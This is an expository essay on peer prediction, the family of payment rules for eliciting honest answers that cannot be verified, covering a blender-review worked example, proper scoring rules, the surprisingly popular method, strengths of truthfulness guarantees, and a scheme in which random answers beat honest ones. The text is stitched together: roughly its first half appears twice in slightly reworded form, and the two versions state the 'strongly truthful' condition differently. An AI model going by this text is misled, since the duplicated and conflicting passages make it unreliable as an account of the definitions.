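# Lying in peer prediction: why truthful reports are not guaranteed

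## What peer prediction is and where it assumes honesty

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people for answers that nobody can check. The organiser of a survey compares each respondent's answer with the answers of other respondents, and sets everyone's pay from the comparison alone. Economists and computer scientists have worked on the theory since 2004, mostly with human respondents in mind, and more recently some have applied it to language models. The best-known results show that honesty earns a respondent the most, provided that the other respondents are honest too. Much of the later literature concerns whether people will be honest.

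Product reviews are the standard example. A shop asks the buyers of a blender whether they are satisfied. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which gave peer prediction its name, observes that writing a review takes a buyer time and helps only strangers, and that she may prefer to be nice. The shop cannot check her answer, because no later event will reveal whether she liked the blender, whereas a weather forecaster's employer can wait for the weather. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons answers can't be checked: the question concerns personal preferences, the event lies far in the future, or the truth costs too much to observe. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) adds the example of a drug trial, where only the patient can tell which side effects she felt.

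A flat fee gives the buyer no reason to lie, but it also gives her no reason to pay attention. Kong (2019) warns in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* that some people paid this way will answer many questions for the money without trying to be accurate.

Peer prediction relies on one person's experience being evidence about other people's. If my blender burnt out in a week, the model is probably poor, and other buyers have probably had trouble with it too. The organiser can therefore treat my answer as a forecast of theirs and score it against the answers they give.

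### A worked example

A respondent's *signal* is what she privately observes or believes about the question. Her *answer* is what she reports, which may differ from her signal. Her *prediction* is her forecast of other respondents' answers.

Suppose the world is either good (the blender is a sound design) or bad, each with probability 1/2. Each buyer independently gets the signal "yes, I am satisfied" with probability 0.9 in a good world and 0.5 in a bad one. Everyone knows these numbers before using the blender. Under this assumption, called the *common prior*, all respondents start from the same probabilities and differ only in their signals. Miller and colleagues illustrate their method with an example that has the same structure but slightly different numbers.

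Before she has a signal, a buyer's chance of a "yes" is

P(yes) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Once she has one, she updates her view of the blender by Bayes' rule, and from that her view of the next buyer, her *peer*. After a "yes":

P(good | yes) = 0.45 / 0.7 = 0.643
P(peer yes | yes) = 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757.

After a "no":

P(good | no) = 0.05 / 0.3 = 0.167
P(peer yes | no) = 0.167 × 0.9 + 0.833 × 0.5 = 0.567.

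The approach works only because the two predictions differ, a property Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. If a bad world also produced "yes" nine times in ten, both kinds of buyer would make the same prediction, and no comparison with a peer could tell them apart.

Both predictions are also above one half. Even the buyer whose blender failed thinks her peer is more likely than not to be satisfied, because failures are no more common than successes in either world.

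### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious payment rule, called *output agreement*, gives two respondents a dollar if their answers match and nothing otherwise. It has a respectable record in practice. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) describes the ESP game, which collected labels for over a hundred million images by giving two players points when they typed the same label for an image.

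In the blender example, if her peer is honest, a buyer with the signal "yes" expects 76 cents from answering "yes" and 24 cents from answering "no", so she tells the truth. A buyer with the signal "no" expects 43 cents from answering "no" and 57 cents from answering "yes", so she lies. Her peer can make the same calculation. If both always answer "yes", they earn a dollar every time, compared with an average of 66 cents if both are honest (the chance of two "yes" signals is 0.53 and of two "no" signals 0.13). The shop then pays the maximum and learns nothing, because good and bad blenders all get a "yes".

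Rewarding agreement therefore discourages people who hold a less common view from reporting it. Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay seller with a spotless record. A customer who has a bad experience still expects the next customer to have a good one, so if the site rewards her for agreeing, she doesn't report the bad experience. Rewarding agreement also discourages people who know more than most from reporting what they know. In the ESP game, as Waggoner and Chen point out, a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know the word "woodcock".

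Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement has a stable outcome in which players report what is common knowledge between them, meaning what each knows, knows the other knows, and so on. The two blender buyers share only the prior, which favours "yes". They also prove that no payment rule without verification can elicit anything more detailed than common knowledge for every possible pattern of information among the players. Every stronger result therefore needs some restriction on how signals relate to one another, such as requiring different signals to lead to different predictions.

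### Scoring a prediction

Paying a respondent for a match rewards her for guessing the more likely answer. A *proper scoring rule* instead pays her for a forecast, and her expected payment is highest when she states the probabilities she actually believes.

The *logarithmic* rule is the simplest. A respondent states a probability q that her peer will answer "yes". She receives ln q if the peer does answer "yes" and ln(1 − q) if the peer answers "no". If her real probability is p, she expects

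p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The derivative of the expected score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. Since the expected score is concave, only the honest report maximizes it. For example, the buyer with the signal "no", whose real probability is 0.567, expects a score of −0.684 if she states 0.567 and −0.771 if she states 0.757, the prediction of a satisfied buyer.

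Some payments that look sensible lack this property. Suppose the shop paid her the probability she had assigned to the peer's actual answer. She would earn 0.509 on average if she stated 0.567, but 0.567 if she said a "yes" was certain, so she would exaggerate.

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, but the organiser can add a constant to every payment and multiply all payments by a positive number without changing which statement is best. The score still falls without limit as the stated probability of what happens approaches zero. Where that matters, Miller and colleagues offer the quadratic and spherical rules, which are also proper but bounded.

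A scoring rule needs an outcome, and in peer prediction the outcome is another person's answer. An honest prediction is therefore a prediction of what the peer will *report*, and if the peer lies, the best prediction is of the lie. The peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues scores the prediction that an answer implies, so answering "no" amounts to stating 0.567. The rule of Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, pays for answers that turn out more common than respondents collectively predicted. Both of these early payment rules remove the penalty on minority views, provided that the answers used for comparison are sincere.

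### Three assumptions that go by the name of honesty

Readers of this literature cannot be sure what "truthful" means. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the word one definition and notes that it has a wider range of meanings elsewhere. Some of the confusion comes from three different assumptions about respondents.

Some methods assume respondents are honest and combine their answers without paying for them. The best-known is the "surprisingly popular" method from *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017). The organiser asks everyone for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then picks the answer that is more popular than predicted.

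The usual example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say it is, but they are wrong. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues explain the method with hypothetical figures in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say "yes", but since it isn't, 60% do. Those 60% believe it is the capital, so they expect 90% to say "yes". The other 40% know it isn't, and know how common the mistake is, so they expect 60%. The average prediction is therefore 78%. Since only 60% actually say "yes", "no" is more common than predicted and wins as the surprisingly popular answer.

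The method works the same way in the blender example, although no buyer is certain of anything. In a bad world half the buyers are satisfied, so a majority vote is no better than chance. The average prediction of "yes" in that world is 66.2% (half the buyers predict 75.7% and half predict 56.7%). The actual share is only 50%, so the method correctly returns "no". In a good world the average prediction is 73.8% and the actual share is 90%, so the method returns "yes".

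This works for a large enough crowd whenever the people who vote for each possible answer think it more likely to be true than other voters do. Hosseini and colleagues state this condition, and the blender example meets it. The method also does well on real questions. According to MIT News, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices.

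But the theorem assumes that people vote according to their beliefs, and nothing in the method penalizes them for voting otherwise. In the bad world, if a third of the dissatisfied buyers answered "yes" while still predicting honestly, the share of "yes" votes would rise above 66.2% and the verdict would flip. This isn't a flaw in a method meant for pooling sincere opinions, but it does mean that the method's successes are not evidence that payment can make people sincere.

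Payment rules start from the weaker assumption that each respondent is honest if the others are. Formally, this is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each respondent, such that nobody can raise her own expected payment by changing her strategy alone, given her signal, the prior and the others' strategies. The equilibrium is *strict* if anyone who changes alone lowers her expected payment. Strictness matters because equilibrium alone is easy to achieve. Miller and colleagues note that if the organiser pays nothing, every pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium, including one where everyone is honest. Waggoner and Chen remark that when rewards are equal, ticking the first box every time may well be easier than thinking.

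Lehmann notes that honesty is a respondent's best choice whatever others do if the organiser scores reports against the truth, but only if the others are honest when the organiser scores reports against each other. Lehmann concludes that nobody should use peer prediction where answers can be verified. An equilibrium proof shows that honesty is stable once people have reached it, but not how they reach it, and the same payment rule will also have equilibria in which people ignore their signals altogether. Lehmann's review of more than 25 such rules found the evidence that they make people more truthful to be sparse and generally weak.

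Peer prediction also assumes that each respondent cares only about the payment. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) explicitly rules out a diner who misreports a restaurant's quality because she wants to send it customers. Lehmann likewise excludes an adviser who has political beliefs of her own and cares what the minister does with the advice. These cases need a different analysis. Even if everyone else is honest, a reviewer whose cousin owns the restaurant will lie if the lie is worth more to her than the payment she gives up.

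In assuming that a respondent cares only about the payment, the proofs also assume that she values money in proportion to its amount, so she maximises her average payment and ignores risk. A cautious respondent may prefer a false answer with steadier pay. Miller and colleagues describe an old remedy, which is to pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. Because the score then sets the probability of winning, even a cautious person wants the highest expected score. They report that this worked well in experiments, though not perfectly. It does not help when a respondent also cares about something other than the payment, such as a cousin's interests.

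### What a payment rule can guarantee

Even assuming that respondents care only about expected payment, payment rules differ in how strongly they guarantee honesty. In what follows, E(F, G) is the payment a respondent expects when she follows strategy F and her peer follows strategy G, and H is the honest strategy.

| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| Truthful equilibrium | E(H, H) ≥ E(F, H) for every F |
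| Informed truthful | E(H, H) ≥ E(F, G) for every F and G, and strictly greater if either strategy ignores the signal |
| Strongly truthful | E(H, H) > E(F, G) for every F and G other than honesty, unless both respondents relabel in the same way |
| Dominantly truthful | E(H, G) ≥ E(F, G) for every F and G, with some strict advantage when the peer is honest |

In a truthful equilibrium, no one gains by lying alone while everyone else is honest, but people may still gain by lying together. Paying for plain agreement doesn't produce a truthful equilibrium in the original blender example, but it does if a bad blender satisfies only one buyer in ten. A dissatisfied buyer then expects her peer to be dissatisfied too with probability 0.82, so she does best by telling the truth. Yet two buyers who always say "yes" still collect the full dollar each, while two honest buyers average 82 cents each.

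Informed truthfulness closes that gap. Shnayder and colleagues introduced it because, they argue, an organiser's greatest fear is that people will skip the work and do as well or better by giving the same answer every time. An informed truthful rule pays strictly less for that, but it may pay some other strategies as much as honesty. For example, students who grade essays from one to five might agree to write "one" whenever they think "one" or "two". They have still read the essays, so an informed truthful rule may pay them as much as honest graders, while a strongly truthful rule pays them less. Shnayder and colleagues think the weaker property is enough in practice, because people who have already done the work can reasonably be expected to report what they found when no other strategy pays more. I find that plausible, but it is a judgement about people and not part of the theorem.

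## What peer prediction is and where it assumes honesty

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people for answers that nobody can check. The organiser of a survey compares each respondent's answer with other respondents' answers and sets everyone's pay from that comparison alone. Economists and computer scientists have worked on the theory since 2004, mostly for human respondents, and some have more recently applied it to language models. The best-known results show that honesty earns a respondent the most, provided the other respondents are honest too. These results leave open whether people will in fact be honest, and much of the later literature concerns that question.

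Product reviews are the standard example. A shop asks the buyers of a blender whether they are satisfied. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the paper that gave peer prediction its name, observes that writing a review takes a buyer time and helps only strangers, and that she may prefer to be nice. An employer can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but no later event will show the shop whether this buyer liked her blender. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons why a check is missing: the question concerns personal preferences, the event lies far in the future, or the truth is too expensive to observe. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) adds the example of a drug trial, where only the patient can tell which side effects she felt.

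A flat fee gives the buyer no reason to lie, but also no reason to answer carefully. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, warns that some people will then answer large numbers of questions for the money without trying to be accurate.

Peer prediction relies on the fact that a person's own experience is evidence about what other people experienced. A buyer whose blender burns out in a week has reason to think that the model is poor and that other buyers have had trouble with it too. Her answer therefore implies a forecast of theirs, and the organiser can score it against the answers they give.

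### A worked example

A respondent's *signal* is what she privately observes or believes about the question. Her *answer* is what she reports, which may differ from her signal. Her *prediction* is her forecast of what other respondents will answer.

Suppose the world is either good (the blender is a sound design) or bad, each with probability 1/2. Each buyer independently gets the signal "yes, I am satisfied" with probability 0.9 in a good world and 0.5 in a bad world, since even a poor design works for half its buyers. All buyers know these numbers before they use the blender. The *common prior* is this assumption that all respondents start from the same probabilities and differ only in their signals. Miller and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar example that uses slightly different numbers.

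Before she has a signal, a buyer's chance of a "yes" is

P(yes) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Once she has one, she updates her view of the blender by Bayes' rule, and from that her view of another buyer, her *peer*. After a "yes":

P(good | yes) = 0.45 / 0.7 = 0.643

P(peer yes | yes) = 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757.

After a "no":

P(good | no) = 0.05 / 0.3 = 0.167

P(peer yes | no) = 0.167 × 0.9 + 0.833 × 0.5 = 0.567.

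The two predictions differ, as the approach requires. Miller and colleagues call this property stochastic relevance. If a bad world also produced "yes" nine times in ten, both kinds of buyer would make the same prediction, and comparing their reports with a peer's could not tell them apart.

Both predictions are also above one half. Even the buyer whose blender failed thinks her peer is more likely than not to be satisfied, because failures don't outnumber successes in either world.

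### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious payment rule, called *output agreement*, gives two respondents a dollar each if their answers match and nothing otherwise. It has worked reasonably well in practice. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) describes the ESP game, in which two players score points when they type the same label for an image. The game collected labels for over a hundred million images.

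In the blender example, if the peer is honest, a buyer with the signal "yes" expects 76 cents from answering "yes" and 24 cents from answering "no", so she tells the truth. But a buyer with the signal "no" expects 43 cents from answering "no" and 57 cents from answering "yes", so she lies. Her peer can make the same calculation. If both always say "yes", each earns a dollar every time, compared with an average of 66 cents if both are honest (the chance of two "yes" signals is 0.53 and of two "no" signals 0.13). The shop then pays the maximum and learns nothing, because good and bad blenders get the same answers.

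Rewarding agreement biases reports against less common views. Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay seller with a spotless record. A customer who has a bad experience still expects the next customer to have a good one, so if the site rewards her for agreeing, she keeps the bad experience to herself. Rewarding agreement also biases reports against knowledge that most people lack. Waggoner and Chen point out that a player in the ESP game who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know the word "woodcock".

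Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement has a strict equilibrium (a stable outcome, defined later) in which players report what is common knowledge between them, meaning what each knows, knows the other to know, and so on. The two blender buyers have only the prior in common, and it favours "yes". Waggoner and Chen also prove that, without verification, no single payment rule can draw out anything more detailed than common knowledge for every possible pattern of information among the players. Every stronger result therefore needs to restrict how signals relate to one another, for example by requiring that different signals lead to different predictions.

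### Scoring a prediction

Paying for a match rewards a respondent for guessing the more likely answer. A *proper scoring rule* instead pays her for a forecast, and her expected payment is highest when she states the probabilities she actually believes.

The *logarithmic* rule is the simplest. A respondent states a probability q that her peer will answer "yes". She receives ln q if the peer does answer "yes" and ln(1 − q) if the peer answers "no". If her real probability is p, she expects

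p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The derivative of the expected score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The expected score is concave in q, so honesty gives the single best score. For example, the buyer with the signal "no" has a real probability of 0.567. Her expected score is −0.684 if she states 0.567, but −0.771 if she states 0.757, the prediction of a satisfied buyer.

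Some payment rules that look sensible lack this property. Suppose the shop paid her the probability she had assigned to the peer's actual answer. Stating her actual belief, a 0.567 chance of a "yes", would earn her 0.509 on average, while stating certainty of a "yes" would earn her 0.567, so she would exaggerate.

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, but the organiser can add a constant to every payment and multiply them all by a positive number without changing which statement is best. The score still falls without limit as the stated probability of what happens approaches zero. Where that matters, Miller and colleagues offer the quadratic and spherical rules, which are also proper.

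A scoring rule needs an outcome, and in peer prediction the outcome is another person's answer. An honest prediction is therefore a prediction of what the peer will *report*, and if the peer lies, the best forecast is a forecast of the lie. The two earliest payment rules share this limitation. The peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues scores the prediction that an answer implies, so answering "no" amounts to stating 0.567. Prelec's (2004) rule, from *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, pays for answers that turn out more common than respondents collectively predicted. Both rules remove the penalty on minority views, provided that the answers used for comparison are sincere.

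### Three assumptions that go by the name of honesty

The word "truthful" can be confusing in this literature because its meaning varies. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) gives it one definition and adds that it has a wider range of meanings elsewhere. Some of the confusion comes from three quite different assumptions about respondents.

Some methods assume respondents are honest and combine their answers without paying for them. The best known is the "surprisingly popular" method from *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017). The organiser asks everyone for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then picks the answer that is more popular than predicted.

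The usual example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It is not, but most people say it is. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, explain the method with hypothetical figures. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say "yes", but in fact 60% do. The 60% who believe it is the capital expect 90% to say "yes". The other 40% know that it isn't and how common the mistake is, so they expect 60%. The average prediction for "yes" is 78%, but only 60% say it, so "no" is more popular than predicted and is chosen as the "surprisingly popular" answer.

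The method works the same way in the blender example, even though no buyer there is certain. In a bad world, half the buyers are satisfied, so a majority vote is equally likely to go either way. Buyers predict on average that 66.2% will say "yes" (half predict 75.7% and half predict 56.7%). The actual share is only 50%, so the method correctly returns "no". In a good world, the average prediction is 73.8% and the actual share is 90%, so the method returns "yes".

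For a large enough crowd, this works whenever the people who vote for each possible truth think it more probable than anyone else does. Hosseini and colleagues state this condition, and the blender example meets it. According to MIT News, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across tests on real questions, which included state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices.

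But the theorem assumes that people vote for what they believe, and nothing in the method penalizes them for voting otherwise. In the bad world, if a third of the dissatisfied buyers answered "yes" while still predicting honestly, the share of "yes" would rise above 66.2% and the verdict would flip. The method is meant to pool sincere opinions, so this is not a criticism of it, but its successes are not evidence that payment can make people report honestly.

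Payment rules start from the weaker assumption that each respondent is honest if the others are. The formal notion is the *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each respondent, in which nobody can raise her expected payment by changing only her own strategy, given her signal, the prior and what the others are doing. The equilibrium is *strict* if anyone who changes alone lowers her expected payment. Strictness matters because equilibrium alone is easy to achieve. Miller and colleagues note that if the organiser pays nothing, every pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium, including one where everyone is honest. Waggoner and Chen add that when rewards are equal, respondents may well find it easier to tick the first box every time than to think about their answers.

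Lehmann compares peer prediction with scoring answers that the organiser can verify. A respondent scored against the truth does best to be honest whatever others do, but one scored against other people's reports does best to be honest only if those reports are honest. Lehmann concludes that nobody should use peer prediction rules where verification is possible. An equilibrium proof shows that honesty is stable once people are honest, but not how they come to be honest, and the same payment rule also has equilibria in which answers ignore the signals altogether. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such rules and found little evidence that they make people more truthful, and most of that evidence was weak.

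Peer prediction also assumes that each respondent cares only about the payment. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, explicitly rule out a diner who misreports a restaurant's quality because she wants to send it customers. Lehmann likewise excludes an adviser whose political beliefs make her care what the policy-maker does with her advice. Even if everyone else reports honestly, a reviewer whose cousin owns the restaurant will still lie if the lie is worth more to her than the payment she gives up.

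In assuming that a respondent cares only about the payment, the proofs also assume that she values money in proportion to its amount, so she maximises her average payment and ignores risk. A cautious respondent may prefer a false answer with steadier pay. Miller and colleagues describe an old remedy, which is to pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. The score then sets the probability of winning, so even a cautious person wants the highest expected score. Miller and colleagues also report experimental evidence that this can work, if imperfectly. The remedy addresses attitudes to risk but not motives other than payment, as in the cousin example.

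### What a payment rule can guarantee

Even when respondents care only about expected payment, payment rules differ in how strongly they guarantee honesty. E(F, G) is what a respondent expects to earn when she follows strategy F and her peer follows G, and H is the honest strategy. *Relabelling* means consistently swapping answers, such as saying "no" whenever one means "yes".

| Guarantee | Condition |
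|---|---|
| Truthful equilibrium | E(H, H) ≥ E(F, H) for every F |
| Informed truthful | E(H, H) ≥ E(F, G) for every F and G, and strictly greater if either strategy ignores the signal |
| Strongly truthful | E(H, H) ≥ E(F, G) for every F and G, with equality only if both are honest or both relabel in the same way |
| Dominantly truthful | E(H, G) ≥ E(F, G) for every F and G, with some strict advantage when the peer is honest |

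In a truthful equilibrium, no one gains by lying alone, but people may still gain by lying together. Plain agreement does not produce a truthful equilibrium in the original blender example. It does if a bad blender satisfies only one buyer in ten, because a dissatisfied buyer then expects her peer to be dissatisfied too with probability 0.82, so truth is her best answer. Yet two buyers who always say "yes" still collect the full dollar, while two honest buyers average 82 cents.

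Informed truthfulness closes that gap. Shnayder and colleagues, who introduced it, argue that an organiser's biggest worry is that people will skip the work and do as well or better by always giving the same answer. An informed truthful rule pays strictly less for this than for honest reporting. But it may still pay some dishonest reports as much as honest ones. For example, students who grade essays from one to five might agree to write "one" whenever they think "one" or "two". Because they have still read the essays, an informed truthful rule may pay them as much as honest graders, whereas a strongly truthful rule pays them less. Shnayder and colleagues think the weaker property is enough in practice, since people who have already done the work will probably report honestly when no other arrangement pays more. This is a plausible assumption about how people behave, but the theorem doesn't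 establish it.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, showed that strong truthfulness has to make its exception for relabelling when rules do not use the prior. In the example, if all the blender buyers swap their answers, the shop receives 70% "no". An honest population for whom "no" was the common signal would send the same reports, and the shop, which sees only reports, must pay both populations alike. So if honesty earned the blender buyers strictly more than swapping, swapping would earn the other population strictly more than honesty. The exception causes little concern, because a swap takes a good deal of coordination and gains nothing.

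Dominant truthfulness means that no strategy earns more than telling the truth, whatever the peer does, so it does not assume that others are honest. A flat fee also meets this condition. The strict part of the definition excludes it, but papers differ on how strong that part is. Kong requires that, when an informative peer is honest, honesty earns strictly more than every strategy except relabelling. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) requires honesty to earn strictly more only than answers that ignore the signal.

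Kong points out that dominant truthfulness does not imply informed truthfulness. Any dominantly truthful rule can be modified to pay each respondent a large bonus whenever her *peer* says "yes". Her own answer cannot affect her bonus, so telling the truth is still her best choice. But if all the respondents say "yes", they all collect the bonus every time, and if it is large enough, they earn more than they would if they all answered honestly. Kong's own rule, which needs at least four similar yes/no questions, has both properties.

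Even then, the claim that honesty is best "whatever the others do" has limits. Kong's proof requires respondents to work without communicating and to follow the same strategy on every question. If the peers' answers carry no information about a respondent's signal, her expected payment is zero whether or not she tells the truth, so honesty is still a best choice but no better than any other strategy.

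## Honest predictions with random answers

A respondent who reports both an answer and a prediction can be honest in one and dishonest in the other. Tianyi Qiu gave a simple demonstration of this at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), in a talk on *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026). The payment rules of 2004 and later already had to address this problem.

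### A test of who knows more

Qiu's first scheme pays nobody and compares two respondents, Alice and Bob, on a question whose answers the organiser cannot judge. Each answers the question and predicts the other's answer. If Alice predicts correctly and Bob does not, the scheme rates Alice the stronger expert. If both predictions are right, or both are wrong, it ranks neither above the other.

The example in the talk is a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3 and back to where it started. The correct answer is 4, because the centre of the small circle travels around a circle of radius 3 + 1 = 4, a path four times as long as the small circle's circumference. The obvious but wrong answer is 3, the ratio of the two radii. According to Qiu, the same puzzle appeared in the SAT, the American college admissions test, in 1982,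 and the person who set it got it wrong.

Suppose Alice knows that the answer is 4 and Bob believes it is 3. Alice also knows that most people give the obvious but wrong answer, so she predicts that Bob will say 3. Bob doesn't realise that the obvious answer is wrong, so he predicts that Alice will say 3 too. Only Alice's prediction is correct, so the scheme picks her, and the organiser learns that the answer is 4 without having to solve the geometry problem.

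Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, put the puzzle to students at leading universities. Of the 217 answers they list, 134 were 3 and only 16 were the correct answer, 4. They also asked what other people would answer, then ranked the answers so that, as far as possible, people who gave a higher-ranked answer predicted the lower-ranked ones and not the reverse. This ranking put 4 at the top. Across 152 questions on mathematics, the board game Go, general knowledge and Chinese pronunciation, the top-ranked answer was correct 134 times and the most popular answer 116 times.

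Both methods assume that people who know more can work out what people who know less will say, but not the other way round. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of asking which American state is closest to Africa. Someone who knows that it is Maine also knows that most people will say Florida.

This doesn't always hold. Kong and colleagues also asked about a city where 85% of taxis are green and the rest are blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time reports seeing a blue taxi, and the probability that it was blue is 41%. Respondents who got this right predicted the common mistake, 80%, but not rarer ones such as 12%. Respondents who made the common mistake did predict the rarer ones. So if Alice answers 41% and Bob answers 12%, Qiu's scheme may well fail to rank her above him.

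Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, under a common prior, extra information never lowers a forecaster's expected score from a proper scoring rule, so knowing more helps Alice predict Bob. But the scheme also requires Bob to fail to predict Alice, and he may fail for reasons unrelated to what she knows. In the circle puzzle, 21 people answered 9. If one of them predicted 3, the scheme would rate her above everyone who both answered and predicted 3, although both answers are wrong.

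Qiu therefore lists a common prior and correct reasoning among the scheme's assumptions, which excludes people who sincerely believe the answer is 9. The results of Kong and colleagues cannot show how much the scheme depends on the remaining assumption, honesty, because they asked respondents to report their true beliefs, paid a flat fee for everything except the Go problems, and left incentives to future work.

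### A false answer that passes the test

Suppose Alice and Bob both know that the answer is 4, and each knows that the other knows. If both are honest, each answers 4 and predicts that the other will too, and the scheme correctly ranks them equally. But if Alice answers 17 and still predicts that Bob will answer 4, her prediction is right and Bob's is wrong, since nobody would have predicted 17. The scheme then ranks Alice as the stronger expert because she gave an answer she knows is false.

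The trick also works against people who don't know the answer. Suppose Alice meets a random respondent from the circle study and predicts that they will answer 3. Her prediction is correct about 62% of the time. If her own answer is 4, she wins all of those encounters except any in which the other person predicted 4. If her own answer is 17, she wins all of them. So the false answer does at least as well as the truth against anybody, and better against people who expect the truth.

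Kong and colleagues discard any answer given by only one respondent or by no more than 3% of them, which partly protects a large survey. This rule would remove a lone 17 but not 9. If several respondents who know the answer is 4 said 9 instead and still predicted 3, their predictions would count in favour of 9 in the ranking, just as they would have for 4.

### A reward for being unpredictable

Qiu then asks how to change the scheme to handle dishonest respondents. The first attempt in the talk rewards Alice for predicting Bob's answer and for giving an answer that Bob fails to predict, and rewards Bob in the same way.

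Unlike a payment for agreement, this does not push the person who knows about Maine to say Florida. An expert among laypeople will often be unpredictable, but so will anyone who answers at random, which requires no expertise. Qiu's counter-strategy is to answer the prediction question honestly and the question itself "entirely at random".

The blender example shows how much this earns. Suppose a respondent gains 1 point for guessing the other's answer and loses 1 point if the other guesses hers. Both kinds of buyer think that a "yes" is more likely than a "no", so Alice and Bob both guess "yes" every time. If both also answer honestly, each guess is right with probability 0.7, and Alice's average is

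0.7 − 0.7 = 0.

If she flips a coin to choose her answer, Bob's guess is right only half the time, and her average rises to

0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

She could do better still by always answering "no". Bob's guess of "yes" would then always be wrong, and she would earn the full 0.7. But once Bob notices and guesses "no" every time, her average falls to 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The coin is safer because Bob can't guess right more than half the time, even if he knows what she is doing.

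With k possible answers, Bob has a 1/k chance of guessing a random answer. Alice's gain from randomising is therefore the chance that he would have guessed her honest answer, minus 1/k. This gain, and so her incentive to lie, is largest when the truth is common knowledge. Suppose Alice and Bob both know that the circle turns four times, and the form offers six options. Honest answers earn each of them 1 − 1 = 0. If Alice instead picks her answer by rolling a die, she earns an average of 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83.

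### The hiding game

To see what happens when both respondents adapt, it helps to replace guesses with probabilities and score them with the logarithmic rule. Let a(x) be the probability that Alice states for Bob answering x, and b(x) the probability that Bob states for Alice answering x. If Alice answers A and Bob answers B, she receives

ln a(B) − ln b(A)

and he receives the same amount with the opposite sign, so the game is zero-sum. Alice's prediction affects only the first term, and her answer affects only the second. In effect the two of them play hide-and-seek twice at the same time. In one game Alice hides by choosing an answer and Bob seeks by predicting it, and in the other they change places.

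In the blender example, this is what Alice earns on average if she predicts honestly, Bob answers honestly, and only her way of answering varies:

| How Alice answers | While Bob expects honesty | After Bob adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 0 | 0 |
| By flipping a coin | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Always "no" | 0.65 | −0.59 |
| Swapping "yes" and "no" | 0.42 | 0 |

Flipping a coin is the only one of these strategies that still beats honesty after Bob adapts. Bob's best reply is to flip a coin too.

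We can find the equilibrium by analyzing the game in which Alice hides. The logarithmic rule is proper, so Bob does best by predicting the real probabilities of her answers, given what he knows. His expected score is −H, where H is the *entropy* of her answer from his point of view, which is the average of −ln p over her possible answers, each weighted by its probability p. Entropy measures his uncertainty. It is zero if he knows what she will say and reaches its maximum, ln k, only if he considers all k answers equally likely.

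Alice gains whatever Bob loses, so she wants H to be as large as possible. H reaches its maximum, ln k, only if each answer has probability 1/k whatever signal Bob has received. Then any prediction other than 1/k for every option lowers Bob's expected score. If he makes that prediction, Alice gets ln k from this game whatever she answers. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

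No other equilibrium exists. All equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game have the same expected payments, so in each one Bob's best prediction must have an expected score of exactly −ln k. He could score more if he could infer anything about Alice's answer from his signal, or if she favoured some answers over others. The same argument applies to Bob's answers and Alice's predictions. In equilibrium, both respondents therefore give answers that are uniform and independent of what the other knows, and both assign probability 1/k to every answer.

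The mathematics predates its use in peer prediction. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) study a game in which a forecaster states probabilities, Nature chooses an outcome, and the forecaster loses −ln of the probability she gave that outcome. They show that, under broad conditions, the distribution with the highest entropy is the best choice for both sides. If Nature may choose any distribution over k outcomes, the highest-entropy distribution is the uniform one.

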